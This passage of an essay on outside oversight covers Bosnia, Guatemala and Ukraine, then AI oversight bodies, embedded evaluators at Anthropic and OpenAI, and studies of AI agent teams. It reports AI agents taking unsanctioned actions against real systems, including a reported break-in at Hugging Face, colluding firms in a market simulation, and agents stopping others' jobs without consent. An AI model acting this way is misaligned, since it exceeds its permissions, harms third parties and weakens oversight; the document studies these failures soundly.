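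The High Representative did not always accept the judges' reading. In 2006 the court held that officials he had dismissed must have some way to challenge their dismissal. The following year he issued an order forbidding Bosnian authorities to set up any procedure for reviewing his decisions. An outsider with enough backing can thus override the judges' interpretation, but only by acting in a way no court would accept from a domestic official. Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin had already compared the office to British colonial rule in India in their 2003 article *Travails of the European Raj*.

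Bosnian institutions have also enforced the High Representative's decisions. In 2023 the assembly of Republika Srpska passed laws rejecting the authority of the Constitutional Court and the High Representative. Christian Schmidt, then the High Representative, annulled them and made it a crime to disobey his decisions. Milorad Dodik, the region's president, signed the laws anyway. In 2025 the country's state court convicted him and banned him from office for six years, and the electoral commission ended his presidency. Yet Mondo's *Izvještaj OHR-a pred Savjetom bezbjednosti UN*, which covers the High Representative's October 2026 report, describes Dodik as still a central political figure who is promising a new constitution for Republika Srpska.

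The same report accuses politicians, mainly from Republika Srpska, of blocking the central government. Parliament did not pass the 2026 budget until 27 July, almost eight months late. RTV Slon's *OHR upozorava* explains that delegates repeatedly walked out of the upper house, leaving too few members for a vote. It adds that open challenges to the constitution were less severe than in early 2025. Officials in Republika Srpska also refuse to follow the Constitutional Court's rulings on who owns state property.

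Foreign governments can abolish the office of High Representative, and they no longer agree on its purpose. Schmidt announced his resignation in May 2026, citing personal reasons. An American diplomat told the UN Security Council that the next High Representative would have a more limited role, according to The Straits Times' *US says next Bosnia peace envoy will have more limited role*. Russia wanted to abolish the post, as Deutschlandfunk's *Russland fordert Abschaffung des Hohen Repräsentanten für Bosnien-Herzegowina* (2026) reported.

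In June the governments that choose the High Representative failed to agree on a successor. Özdemir (2026) reports in *Bosna Hersek'te yeni yüksek temsilcinin seçimi konusunda uzlaşı sağlanamadı* that the United States blamed European indecision and said it would have to reassess its own role. The governments failed again in July and kept Louis Crishock as acting High Representative (Oslobođenje, *Stiglo zvanično saopštenje PIC-a*, 2026). He was still acting High Representative in December, with the full powers of the office, as he stressed in N1's *Acting High Representative Louis Crishock urges Bosnia's leaders to tackle reforms*.

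The assembly of Republika Srpska has meanwhile demanded that the foreign judges on the Constitutional Court resign within 30 days. The constitution reserves three of the court's nine seats for foreigners. According to RTV Slon's *Crishock*, he replied that the constitution determines who sits on the court and that only the national parliament can change it. He did not threaten to use his own powers.

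### Guatemala's commission against impunity

The International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG in Spanish) had much less formal power. Guatemala agreed to it in a treaty with the United Nations, and it began work in 2007. Its foreign investigators were to help expose criminal networks linked to the state, many of them dating from the civil war. The investigators could not convict anyone or bring a criminal case alone. They worked with Guatemalan prosecutors, who took the cases to Guatemalan courts.

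The commission therefore needed allies, and found them in two attorneys general, Claudia Paz y Paz and Thelma Aldana. In 2015 it helped Aldana's office uncover a customs fraud called La Línea, and President Otto Pérez Molina resigned and was arrested as a result. *CICIG in Guatemala (2007–2019)* reports 1,540 indictments in 120 cases over the commission's lifetime.

International Crisis Group's *Saving Guatemala's Fight Against Crime and Impunity* (2018) reports that the murder rate also fell, by an average of 5 percent a year after 2007. To estimate how much of this was due to the commission, researchers used records from similar countries to model Guatemala without it. The Monkey Cage's *Central Americans are fleeing violence. Guatemala's judicial reform model could help* (2018) puts the difference at nearly three fewer murders a year per 100,000 people. International Crisis Group estimates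 that this amounted to more than 4,500 fewer murders between 2007 and 2017.

Trejo and Nieto-Matiz (2023), in *Containing Large-Scale Criminal Violence Through Internationalized Prosecution*, also credit the commission's work with local police and prosecutors for a sustained fall in murders. A preprint of their article put the number of prevented murders above 18,000. Both teams compared Guatemala with a hypothetical version without the commission and found that murders fell, but one estimate is four times the other. The size of the estimate clearly depends on which countries and years a researcher uses for comparison.

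Ordinary justice improved less, if it improved at all. In a critical assessment, IBI Consultants estimated that 98 percent of crimes went unpunished in 2018, about the same as in 2002. It found only fragmentary evidence that the police and prosecutors had become more capable, and reported that many people thought the commission chose its cases for political reasons. Those who wanted the commission to pursue powerful networks would reply that it was never meant to solve every ordinary crime.

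*Untouchable Forces* (2020) reports a survey experiment in which Guatemalans regarded the commission as effective, but this did little to improve their view of the country's own security forces. Reminding people of the commission's successes even made them less inclined to think that the state should be the one to deal with crime.

The commission's mandate lasted two years, and the president had to request each renewal. Pérez Molina requested one in April 2015, a week after the customs scandal broke, under pressure from protesters and the United States. Jimmy Morales, who became president in 2016, requested one renewal but refused in 2018 to request another. The commission had investigated his campaign finances, and his brother and son were on trial for fraud. A court later acquitted them both. The Constitutional Court blocked Morales's attempts to expel the commission's head and to end the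 treaty early, but it could not make him request another renewal. The commission closed in September 2019.

The commission had strengthened a group of officials without changing who could dismiss them. Guatemala kept the special prosecutor's office that had worked with the commission, but in 2021 Attorney General Consuelo Porras, whom Morales had appointed in 2018, dismissed the office's head, who fled the country. More than twenty other prosecutors and judges went into exile.

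### Ukraine's anti-corruption bodies

After protesters drove out President Viktor Yanukovych in 2014, Ukraine created an investigative bureau, NABU, and a special prosecutor's office, SAPO, to pursue corruption among senior officials. Western governments and lenders made much of their support conditional on such reforms. The new agencies' cases soon stalled in the ordinary courts, so Ukrainian activists and the International Monetary Fund pressed for a separate High Anti-Corruption Court.

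The foreigners also wanted a say in choosing its judges. Under a 2018 law, six foreign experts, mostly former judges and prosecutors, examined the candidates together with Ukraine's selection commission. If three experts doubted a candidate's honesty or competence, the candidate could continue only if a majority of the two groups combined, including at least three experts, voted in favor. In early 2019 this procedure eliminated 42 of 113 candidates. The president then appointed 38 of the remaining candidates.

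The experts could not tell the judges how to decide a case or interpret a statute, but they influenced the court before it heard any cases. As in Sierra Leone's grant contest, the outsiders focused on who would do the work. The experts' veto was also hard to reinterpret because it only required counting votes.

Ukraine's leaders tried to end the independence of NABU and SAPO in July 2025, after NABU began investigating people close to President Volodymyr Zelensky. On 22 July parliament voted to give the prosecutor general, whom the president nominates, more control over both agencies, and Zelensky signed the law that evening. Avaz's *Najveći protesti od početka rata* reports the largest protests since Russia's full-scale invasion and a warning from the European Union's enlargement commissioner that the law was "a serious step back". Parliament restored the agencies' independence on 31 July.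 The Censor.NET article *Ukraine has established independent institutions to combat corruption. I fully support them* sets out this sequence of events.

Ukraine depended on the European Union for money and hoped to join it, so the effect of the protests is hard to separate from the EU's. Foreign pressure had not prevented the law. In an editorial reprinted by Avaz, the Kyiv Independent argued that Western governments had once given aid in exchange for reform but had become less demanding after the invasion. The newspaper also feared that the war had made mass protest impossible, but added that a protest had just begun in Kyiv.

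The agencies kept investigating people close to the president. In November 2025 they exposed an alleged kickback scheme at the state nuclear power company, and Zelensky's chief of staff resigned after investigators searched his home. Outsiders are still asking for changes. 24 Канал's *Экспертиза для НАБУ и САП станет независимой* reports that members of parliament proposed a law in August 2026 to give the agencies access to independent forensic experts, which the European Union requires under its aid programme.

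Such demands may not always come from abroad. In June 2026 a former anti-corruption prosecutor alleged that the heads of the agencies were passing off their own wishes as European requirements, according to UNN's *Керівники НАБУ та САП через Марту Кос просувають власні інтереси*. This is one side's claim in a bitter dispute, but insiders elsewhere have used outsiders to get what they wanted, as Arkansas's head of prisons did when he welcomed a lawsuit.

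UNN's *NABU, SAPO and HACC are turning into a "parallel government"* quotes a more general criticism from The Economist, that the agencies and the court have "become a law unto themselves". Politicians who cannot interfere with an investigator also have trouble correcting one who abuses the job. Courts outside the anti-corruption system also have problems. As EU membership talks opened in June 2026, Dubenko (2026) warned in *Ukraine's EU Bid Overshadowed by Court Controversies* that unfinished judicial reforms put Ukraine's progress at risk.

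### Who could end it

| Case | Source of the outsiders' power | Insiders who used it | Who could end it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American police | Civil rights law and a judge's order | Some police chiefs and city officials | The judge; the Justice Department could also decline to sue | New policies and records; a citizens' commission in Oakland |
| Bosnia | A peace agreement and foreign governments | The state court and electoral commission | The foreign governments | Common number plates and a state court, but also a blocked parliament |
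| Guatemala | A treaty with the United Nations | Two attorneys general and their prosecutors | The president | A special prosecutor's office without its former leaders |
| Ukraine | Loans, aid and the prospect of EU membership | Activists, investigators and judges | Parliament and the president | Both agencies and the court, still active in 2026 |

Guatemala's arrangement had the most obvious flaw, because a president under investigation could close the commission by letting its mandate expire. The American and Bosnian arrangements avoided this, since a police chief cannot dismiss a federal judge and Dodik could not dismiss Schmidt. But both arrangements depended partly on the U.S. government, which lost interest for reasons that had little to do with whether the police or Bosnia's parliament had improved.

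Ukraine's leaders had as much legal power over the agencies as Morales had over the commission, but they gave way within nine days because using it had set off protests and put their membership talks at risk. Guatemalans also protested, and most of them supported the commission, but Morales had no membership talks to lose, and the United States did little to stop him. Someone designing an institution can write a dismissal procedure but can't ensure that people will protest to defend the institution.

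The self-reference thesis explains only some of these setbacks. Bosnia's Constitutional Court decided for itself how to classify a foreigner's decree, and American officers may have taken new rules about stops as a reason to stop fewer people. But Morales did not misread the treaty, and Bosnian delegates who walk out before a vote know what the High Representative wants them to do.

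## Who defines the roles of today's AI oversight bodies?

Guatemala's commission closed because the president it had investigated could let its mandate lapse. Several of the bodies that now oversee AI developers could lose their role just as easily, in some cases through a decision by the company they oversee. The table lists the main ones as of December 2026. The first three are government offices. OpenAI and Anthropic set up the next two to oversee themselves, and the rest are evaluators to whom the two companies give access by contract.

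| Body | Who created its role | Who chooses its people | What it can do without anyone's consent | Who can change or end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission and EU legislators | The Commission | Demand documents and test models; the Commission can then impose fines | The Commission can reorganise it; legislators can change its powers |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | The science ministry | Test models that anyone can download | Ministers |
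| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Test models that anyone can download | The commerce secretary or the president; Congress |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic | Trustees choose their successors | Elect most of Anthropic's directors | Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of stockholders |
| OpenAI Foundation's board | OpenAI's founders | The board fills its own seats | Appoint and remove the company's directors; halt a release | The board, within limits agreed with two state attorneys general |
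| METR's team at Anthropic | An agreement with Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR, which employs the team | Publish conclusions, minus redactions | Anthropic and METR |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Agreements with OpenAI | OpenAI chose the four organisations | Publish conclusions within an agreed scope, minus redactions | OpenAI and each assessor |

### Three government offices

The European Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024 as part of its own administration. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The office can demand documents and evaluate models, either on its own or with outside experts. The Commission can tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to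 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office is outside the developers in the basic sense that they neither pay nor appoint its staff. It also belongs to a different legal system from the American companies that build most of the leading models, and it has authority over them only because they do business in Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports the policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that enforcing the Act against such companies is politically fragile. The most detailed safety rules are in a code of practice that binds only the companies that signed it. Even the Act's testing duty doesn't require a developer to bring in a third party.

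The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that the government formed in 2023. It is part of the science ministry, and no statute gives it a mandate. It tests unreleased models only if companies submit them, and it can't require companies to change them. Ministers changed its purpose in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

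The institute can still publish findings that embarrass others or itself. In July 2026 it reported that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its tests. According to Schwab and colleagues, it counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

The American office has changed even more, and Congress did not vote on its creation or any of the changes. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's standards agency. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to concentrate on national security risks, evaluate foreign AI systems and resist burdensome regulation abroad.

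Developers give the center access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. It needs no agreement to test a model that anyone can download, and in 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both the center and the British institute are government bodies separate from the companies, so a minister who wants good relations with the industry can redirect them without persuading a court or a legislature.

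### Old institutions with new AI duties

Most governments have given AI oversight to institutions they already had. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies that help govern general-purpose AI in nineteen countries and the European Union. Governments had created only 31 for AI. Of the 113 older bodies, 84 had since acquired a formal AI mandate, and the other 29 did existing work that happened to cover AI.

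Only nine of the 144 bodies count as dedicated AI regulators, but five of those nine, including the British institute, have no enforcement powers. About half of the 144 have some enforcement powers, but only four of the 31 created for AI do: the EU AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill. The people who know how to test a model therefore usually work in a different organization from those who can punish its developer.

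The researchers chose jurisdictions that have no frontier AI developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators. They kept a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it addressed risks specific to such systems. This left 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. From these they extracted 382 provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

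Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 let organisations assess themselves. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one European and one South Korean, require a model's developer to evaluate it.

The study, which is still a draft, leaves out the United States and China, so the American center is not among the 144. It also leaves out defence and national security. The researchers did not choose the jurisdictions at random, and they took part of their framework from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers that framework best. They counted a body only if one of the documents named it, and recorded its formal powers without checking whether it had the staff or money to use them.

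An oversight body can also have more power in practice than it has formally. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, the central bank's guidance on AI is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence.

Older institutions tend to fit AI into the categories they already use, as the self-reference thesis would predict. South Korea's AI law creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The country's financial supervisor asks financial companies to report them through the existing system for financial incidents, which does not cover an AI failure in a hospital. A duty designed for data breaches or suspicious payments may not apply when a model fails in some other way. But officials can revise these categories to cover new cases. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example,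 told companies to report suspicions that arise from the use of deepfakes or generative AI.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it created a company in 2019 to raise money from investors, it left the nonprofit's board in charge so that directors without a duty to maximise profit could put safety first. On 17 November 2023 the board used this power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

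More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale. Within five days the board agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. A law firm later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

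Hart would not have been surprised that a valid decision failed when the people it depended on refused to accept it. The employees had no formal part in choosing the chief executive, but without them the board would have had no working company to govern. Some critics blamed the directors for explaining their decision badly. A better explanation might have kept more employees on the board's side, but it would not have changed what the employees stood to lose.

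In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a structure that would end its nonprofit's control of the company, arguing that it needed to raise far more money than its existing structure allowed. Former employees and charities objected that this would betray the purpose that people had founded and supported OpenAI to serve. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, the company dropped that part of the plan in May 2025.

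Under the arrangement completed that October, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 percent of the company. It appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model, and on safety questions the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders.

The foundation has legal authority over the company but is hardly outside it. When the arrangement took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Delaware's attorney general required the foundation to have a second director who was not on the company's board within a year. Two such directors can ask difficult questions but are too few to outvote the rest.

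The attorneys general are more clearly outside OpenAI, because their powers come from state law and the company can't revoke them. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Bonta described this as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

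### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect a majority of its directors, which is meant to stop the board from neglecting the public when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and they choose their successors. In 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman suggested that the trust might be powerless, because a large enough majority of stockholders could change its terms and Anthropic had not said how large that majority had to be.

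If that is right, investors who disliked the trustees' choices could weaken the trust rather than argue with them. The trust is financially independent of Anthropic, but its role exists only because Anthropic's governing documents provide for it.

The trustees also act indirectly. They can elect a director who cares about safety, but that director must rely mostly on the executives whom the board supervises to learn what is happening inside the company.

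### METR's desks at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Both companies also committed to independent assessment under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control the reports. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings without editorial control by the company. But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that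 this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them much as they would to a colleague. The six have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

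Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports. In return, the six evaluators accept binding confidentiality agreements. Even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the evaluators' work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

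So far only METR has these rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has this level of access and is reviewing the part of a company risk report on chemical and biological weapons. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can make redactions.

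Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can examine the secret material and tell the public their conclusions. The company compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner or decline to have one.

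The members of METR's team now hold a role that Anthropic defined, so they are no longer outside the company in the plainest sense. They are still outside it in that METR employs them and they apply METR's standards of evidence. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models, which it also needs for its research and engineering (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

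Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In the same document, Anthropic admits that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be allowed to see. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

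### What Anthropic redacted

METR had begun another review of Anthropic before the October agreement, and the results show how much redaction can matter. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI had caused much of the speedup.

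METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasoning. The evaluators had the right to disclose the redactions, and they listed the important kinds of evidence they could and could not discuss.

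Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR (quoted in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is a serious argument, but Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decides how much of it is necessary.

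METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also found that Anthropic's public report understated how much the company's progress had sped up.

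For this review, Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. The October terms limit redactions to narrow categories, so the embedded team may be able to publish more. How much more depends largely on how Anthropic interprets those categories, since commercially valuable technical details are often also the best evidence of risk.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive or work against their developers. Transluce is examining whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough, and Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training. All four can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

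Apollo's terms are the most fully described. Six of its researchers will spend four months examining four claims, one of which is that training did not reward models for subverting their overseers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes the rules on publication. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

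OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

The other assignments are also narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce has six weeks and can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

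Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such assessments, which it expects to deepen over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

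An assessor with four months to test four claims may produce firmer answers than one free to look at everything. But the company that chooses the questions can avoid those it does not want answered, and a reader who sees only the published findings may not notice what is missing.

Evaluators also need allies inside, as Guatemala's commission did. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's part of that investigation. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. Employees deciding what to tell the new assessors will have heard about the dismissals, whether or not they were justified.

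## Can institutions made up of AI agents be fully designed?

OpenAI's assessors depend on employees who may fear for their jobs, and a designer can't directly change those fears. A designer can much more easily change the instructions, tools and memory of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Developers now run such agents in teams with managers, reviewers and shared records. If institutions are hard for outsiders to design because people hold the roles, the difficulty might disappear when software holds them.

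### What code can settle

A court's verdict depends on officials accepting it, but a software designer can enforce a rule without the agents' acceptance. If the permission system has no flaws, an agent without permission to publish a document cannot publish it, whatever the other agents think. Boer and Sileno point out that the architecture of such a system already distributes powers, duties and chances to contest a decision.

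Programs can also penalize agents that break rules. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two firms that repeatedly chose how much to make of two products. The firms could collude by dividing the products between them, which would earn both more. The researchers ran the market 90 times each with no rules, with a written ban on collusion, and with a program that issued warnings, fines and suspensions from a published list. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without rules, 44 percent with the ban and 5.6 percent with the program.

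The program had no payoffs of its own, unlike the officer in Basu's game, who could earn more by ignoring violations. However, it detected collusion partly with the same measures the researchers used to score the results, such as how far each firm specialised. The firms may therefore have learned to avoid the measured pattern more than to compete. Their profits fell by about 16 percent, but the fines may explain part of that.

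A designer can also rerun the same population under different rules. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) gave four buyer agents values of 100, 90, 70 and 50 for an item, and four seller agents costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best three trades produce a total gain of (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120. The agents achieved 88.6 percent of this gain when a program collected sealed offers and matched them, and 56.4 percent when it paired the agents at random to bargain.

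These results depended heavily on the model. Agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved the full gain under central matching but only 35.2 percent of it in an auction where traders arrived one at a time. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81.4 percent in the same auction. Knowing the trading rules is therefore not enough to predict the outcome. Chupilkin adds that companies may change their models, so repeating the same experiment exactly might give different numbers.

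### Törnberg's proposal

Törnberg (November 2026) argued in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that AI researchers had concentrated on individual agents and should also study the rules that connect them. He derived seven principles from research on human institutions and applied them to science done by AI agents.

| Principle | Example for a scientific journal | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
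| Everyone contributes to shared work | Operators must review papers to earn the right to submit them | Superficial reviews and collusion |
| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Editors keep their powers by performing well, and authors can appeal | Established editors accumulate power |
| Different functions stay separate | Reviewers judge soundness separately from importance | Poorer coordination |
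| Judgements are independent | Reviewers use different models and don't see each other's reviews first | Different agents may still share the same errors |
| Criticism leads to correction | The journal rewards replications and updates the standing of old claims | Pointless challenges |
| People set the direction | People choose research goals and agents choose methods | Agents pursue whatever is easy to measure |
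| The institution learns | Researchers compare rules by experiment and revise them | Rules that work alone may clash when combined |

Törnberg wants researchers to give populations of AI agents the same models, tasks and resources but different rules. One population might have to review papers in order to publish, while another reviewed voluntarily. Researchers would measure what each population achieves, for instance by planting errors in manuscripts and seeing whether reviewers catch them. They would separately measure whether each population keeps to the purposes and limits people have set. Törnberg accepts that no experiment can show whether those purposes are legitimate.

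He also warns that principles drawn from human institutions may not work for AI agents. A human reviewer has a lasting identity and a reputation to lose, whereas an operator can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent. Törnberg would therefore hold the people or organisations behind the agents responsible. Another difference is that agents using the same model may share errors, so an agent guarding another, as in Hurwicz's circle of guards, may miss whatever the other missed.

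Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI research agents that applies five of the principles. The journal has a machine-readable constitution and a public log of decisions, but his article includes no experimental results from it. Other researchers have run experiments on how agents behave in groups.

### Safe agents in less safe teams

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents that used the same Claude model. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders, who could not message one another.

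One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27 people, which cost an average of $1,080 per test patient before counting discharges.

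Teams tended to sacrifice more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. On the second task, building a news recommender that traded readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing an agent alone, or a team on one task, is therefore a poor way to predict how a team will do on another task.

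Srinivasan and colleagues then reorganised the teams. The table shows the estimated safety gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Name a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Have the manager write a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document together | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Use a single agent instead | 24.1 | 12.4 |

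The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole system and could change anyone's code. Naming a lead closed the gap on the sepsis task on average, but its gain on the news task could easily be due to chance, as could the group chat's gain on the sepsis task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Only the combination of lead and document worked fairly consistently.

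Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to fix it if they saw it missing sick patients. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task but only 16 percent on the news task. The behaviours may not have caused the gap even on the sepsis task, because the researchers only observed them and did not assign them at random.

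### When each person has an agent

The agents in those teams had a common task, whereas the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) worked for different people and had to share something. The study used 77 scenarios across four settings and tested up to five models in each setting. In every setting, separate agents generally did worse as a group than a single agent serving everyone.

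In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 percent if they could message one another and 7 percent if they could not. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's Qwen models often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without the consent of those people's agents. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher, so forbidding it may make the group less efficient.

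The researchers found remedies that worked, but they differed between settings. In a simulated clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook the patients they displaced. Three extra instructions, including one not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 percent. Without those instructions, Opus 5's coordinator succeeded 84.3 percent of the time.

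Agents often completed group food orders and bookings before reading a message about somebody's special request. Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which Opus 5 agents had failed to honour the request. The reruns succeeded 45.5 percent of the time with no changes and 47.4 percent when only a lead agent could check out. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1 percent.

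The same contrast between hard limits and advice appears on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that regularly download their instructions from the platform. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of changes to these instructions. A cap on new accounts cut their average first-day activity by 88 percent. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the agents' checklist. But designers can also misjudge hard limits. After Moltbook simultaneously required agents to solve puzzles before their posts appeared and relaxed its rules on following others, the share of posts flagged as spam rose from 8.3 to 15.6 percent.

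Results like these support Popper's piecemeal engineering over trying to get everything right at the start. The researchers had to see a failure before they could find its remedy, but they could then test the remedy on the same scenarios with little risk to anyone.

### Conventions that nobody wrote

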